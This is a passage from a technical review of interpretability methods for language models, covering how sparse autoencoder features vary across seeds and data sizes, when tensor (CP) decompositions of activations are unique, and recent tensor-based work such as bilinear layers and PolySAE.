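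Agreement was higher with longer training, fewer latents in total and fewer active latents. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, because absorption also increases with longer training and fewer active latents. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of latents active. But a penalty can produce agreement by itself, so the higher agreement does not make their features more likely to be the model's own.

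Seed dependence also affects comparisons between layers. Another group had successfully matched features from adjacent layers of the Gemma 2 models, using SAEs from Gemma Scope. The developers told Paulo and Belrose that all SAEs in that collection had started from the same seed, so Paulo and Belrose think the matching probably depended on the shared seed.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more data makes the features agree, by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens reproduced the model's behaviour almost as well as the reference. Scores for how well a description predicts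 a feature's activity did not rise consistently with more data, and in several settings they fell. So neither a good reconstruction nor a good description is evidence that the features have stopped changing as data is added.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of it. The theorem has four conditions:

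- Both runs have the same architecture, objective and preparation of the data.
- As the data grow, the training error approaches its true average for all settings of the SAE at once.
- Training gets close to the best possible fit.
- All best fits have the same features, up to order, and every other set of features is worse by a definite margin.

The theorem assumes its fourth and last condition, identifiability, without proving it. The third condition is also doubtful. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of SAE training, and these would violate the third condition even if the fourth held.

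Later work on seeds suggests that the fourth may fail as well. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found that different SAEs learn features that span similar spaces, even in different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional spaces that recur across seeds. They suspect that the choice of axes within these spaces is ambiguous. If so, the rotation ambiguity remains, but only in the part of the activations where sparsity does not remove it.

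### Looking for a third mode

A valid third mode could remove this ambiguity even if the factors have negative entries, since neither Jennrich's argument nor Kruskal's theorem requires non-negativity. Superposition would not be an obstacle either, because the number of free parameters in an array of 4,096 units by 1,000 prompts by 1,000 conditions allows about 672,000 components, many more than there are units. Sparse factors may be exceptions, so an analyst would still have to check the fitted ones. The possible third modes differ in how well they are aligned and in how well they separate the components.

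**Matched prompts.** An experimenter can insert the same 50 countries into 20 templates, such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is", and record the residual stream at the last token. This gives a unit × country × template array. Its indices are aligned by design, because France is the same country in every template and the last token always has the same role. If the factors have no special dependencies, Kruskal's theorem guarantees a unique decomposition for up to 68 components.

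But alignment alone does not make the factors unique. Suppose the network adds a vector for the country to a vector for the template. Every component of the country vector then has the same strength in all templates, so its template factor is (1, 1, …, 1). Because these factors are parallel, the rotation ambiguity remains among the country components. The experiment can separate them only if different templates strengthen different country features, as questions about currency and climate might. If a template changes the direction of a feature and not just its strength, CP no longer fits.

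A coordinate-by-token-by-layer array of residual stream activations is formally aligned, because the residual stream has the same coordinates at every layer. But CP also requires each feature to keep the same direction across layers. Later layers may represent the same information in a different direction, and the shared seed in Gemma Scope weakens the existing evidence that features persist.

Even if every feature entered the stream at one layer and stayed unchanged, many features could share the same layer factor. Each factor would be 0 before the entry layer and 1 from then on, so a model with 32 layers would have only 32 possible factors. If it had 131,072 features, at least 4,096 of them would have to enter at the same layer, and CP could not separate these without relying on zeros in the other modes.

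A crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, avoids the assumption of fixed directions. It has one set of latents and a separate direction for each latent in every layer. Barez and colleagues include it among methods for features that span layers. Saini and Papalexakis used the same structure for image networks, and the crosscoder has the same drawback, because stacking the layers into one tall matrix removes the third mode.

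Training checkpoints can supply the third mode. Developers can save a model at many points during training and run the same text through each copy. The tokens and coordinates then match across copies, and each copy continues from the previous one, so checkpoints are better aligned than layers. Copies from separate training runs would not be aligned.

CP would suit features that keep their direction while growing at different rates. Two features learned together would have parallel factors in the training-time mode, and a feature whose direction drifts would need several components. Adding checkpoints would not help if neighbouring ones were almost the same. Williams and colleagues had already used training time as a mode, but with a single component, so uniqueness was not at issue.

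PARAFAC2 might seem suitable for token positions, but its constant-overlap rule is implausible when one prompt is about cooking and the next about law.

### Tensors in weights and decoders

A keyword search for preprints in October 2026 found none that fit a CP decomposition to a language model's recorded activations, although a single search can miss work that uses other terms. In an August 2026 survey, Tarasov and colleagues divide the life of a language model into seven stages and rank interpretability as the second least developed in its use of tensor methods, after tokenization. They discuss three substantial works that apply tensor methods to interpretability, none of which decomposes an array of recorded activations.

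One of the three, TensorLens, describes the whole model as a four-way array that changes with the input. Another, on bilinear layers, removes the fixed function from a gated feed-forward layer, so each hidden unit just multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. If p, w and v are a unit's output weights and its two sets of input weights, the layer's weight tensor is

T = Σ_r p_r ⊗ w_r ⊗ v_r

This is already a CP decomposition with one component per hidden unit. Suppose the layer has R inputs, R hidden units and R outputs, with R ≥ 2, and its three weight matrices are invertible. Then the Kruskal ranks of those matrices sum to 3R, which is at least 2R + 2, so the decomposition of T is unique. A CP fit would return the hidden units themselves, which may each respond to several unrelated things, so the components would be identifiable but no easier to interpret than the neurons.

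Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, propose replacing a network's weight matrices with chains of smaller tensors. They hope the new internal indices between these tensors will help researchers follow features through the network. They also point out that inserting a matrix X and its inverse between two neighbouring tensors leaves the weights unchanged. The internal indices therefore have the same ambiguity as the factors of a matrix, and interpreting them requires a reason to prefer one choice of X.

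The third work discussed by Tarasov and colleagues changes the SAE. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, argue that an ordinary SAE cannot represent "Starbucks" as a combination of "star" and "coffee", because it only adds features. Their version keeps the usual latents z but adds products of two or three latents to the reconstruction. The contribution of all pairs is

Σ_r c_r (u_r · z)²

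where u_r is a set of weights over the latents and c_r is a direction in the residual stream. Expanding the square gives a term for each pair of latents. These terms form an array of direction by latent by latent, which the formula writes as a CP decomposition with the same factor in two modes, like Carroll and Chang's model of similarity judgments. Usually 64 components were enough.

This suits the thresholded unit for which both non-negativity and sparsity failed. When a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals a · b, so the decoder can describe that unit with the latents a and b, without a third latent for the pair.

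Koromilas and colleagues require the vectors u_r to be perpendicular and of length 1. This condition alone does not remove the rotation ambiguity, although they state that it does, because perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular when they all rotate together. The squares remove the ambiguity for the 64 vectors in the pair term, provided no two directions c_r are parallel, because the decomposition then satisfies Kruskal's condition. The remaining vectors appear only in the linear part and can still rotate. Uniqueness here also concerns only the interactions between latents that one SAE has already learned, and does not guarantee that another seed would produce the same latents.

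Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE with 16,384 latents on each of four language models. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well a single latent could identify a topic, language or sentiment. PolySAE raised the score by about 8 points on average, with similar reconstruction error. The gain was largest for GPT-2 Small, where the score for one type of SAE rose from 67.1 to 77.9, and smallest for Gemma 2 2B, where the score for the same type rose from 67.7 to 68.4.

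The strength of each interaction had a correlation of 0.06 with how often its two latents were active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance between latents in an ordinary SAE. But a covariance measures joint activity almost by definition, while the interaction strength is a decoder weight, so the gap between the correlations is little evidence that the interactions are meaningful. The low correlation does show that the interactions don't just record which latents occur together. GPT-4o-mini rated how well 70,000 of the stronger interactions matched the combined concept, and gave 12% a score above 0.9 out of 1.

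In a steering test on GPT-2 Small, Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of two latents, such as "Canada" and "oil", and checked whether a target such as "Keystone" became more likely. PolySAE improved the target's rank in 230 of 324 cases compared with no steering, and it beat an ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 concepts. The added vector was the sum of the two ordinary directions, with no product term, so the result suggests that training with products improves the individual features but does not test the interactions. Testing those would require adding the pair's own direction from the decoder and comparing it with directions from pairs that have no such meaning.
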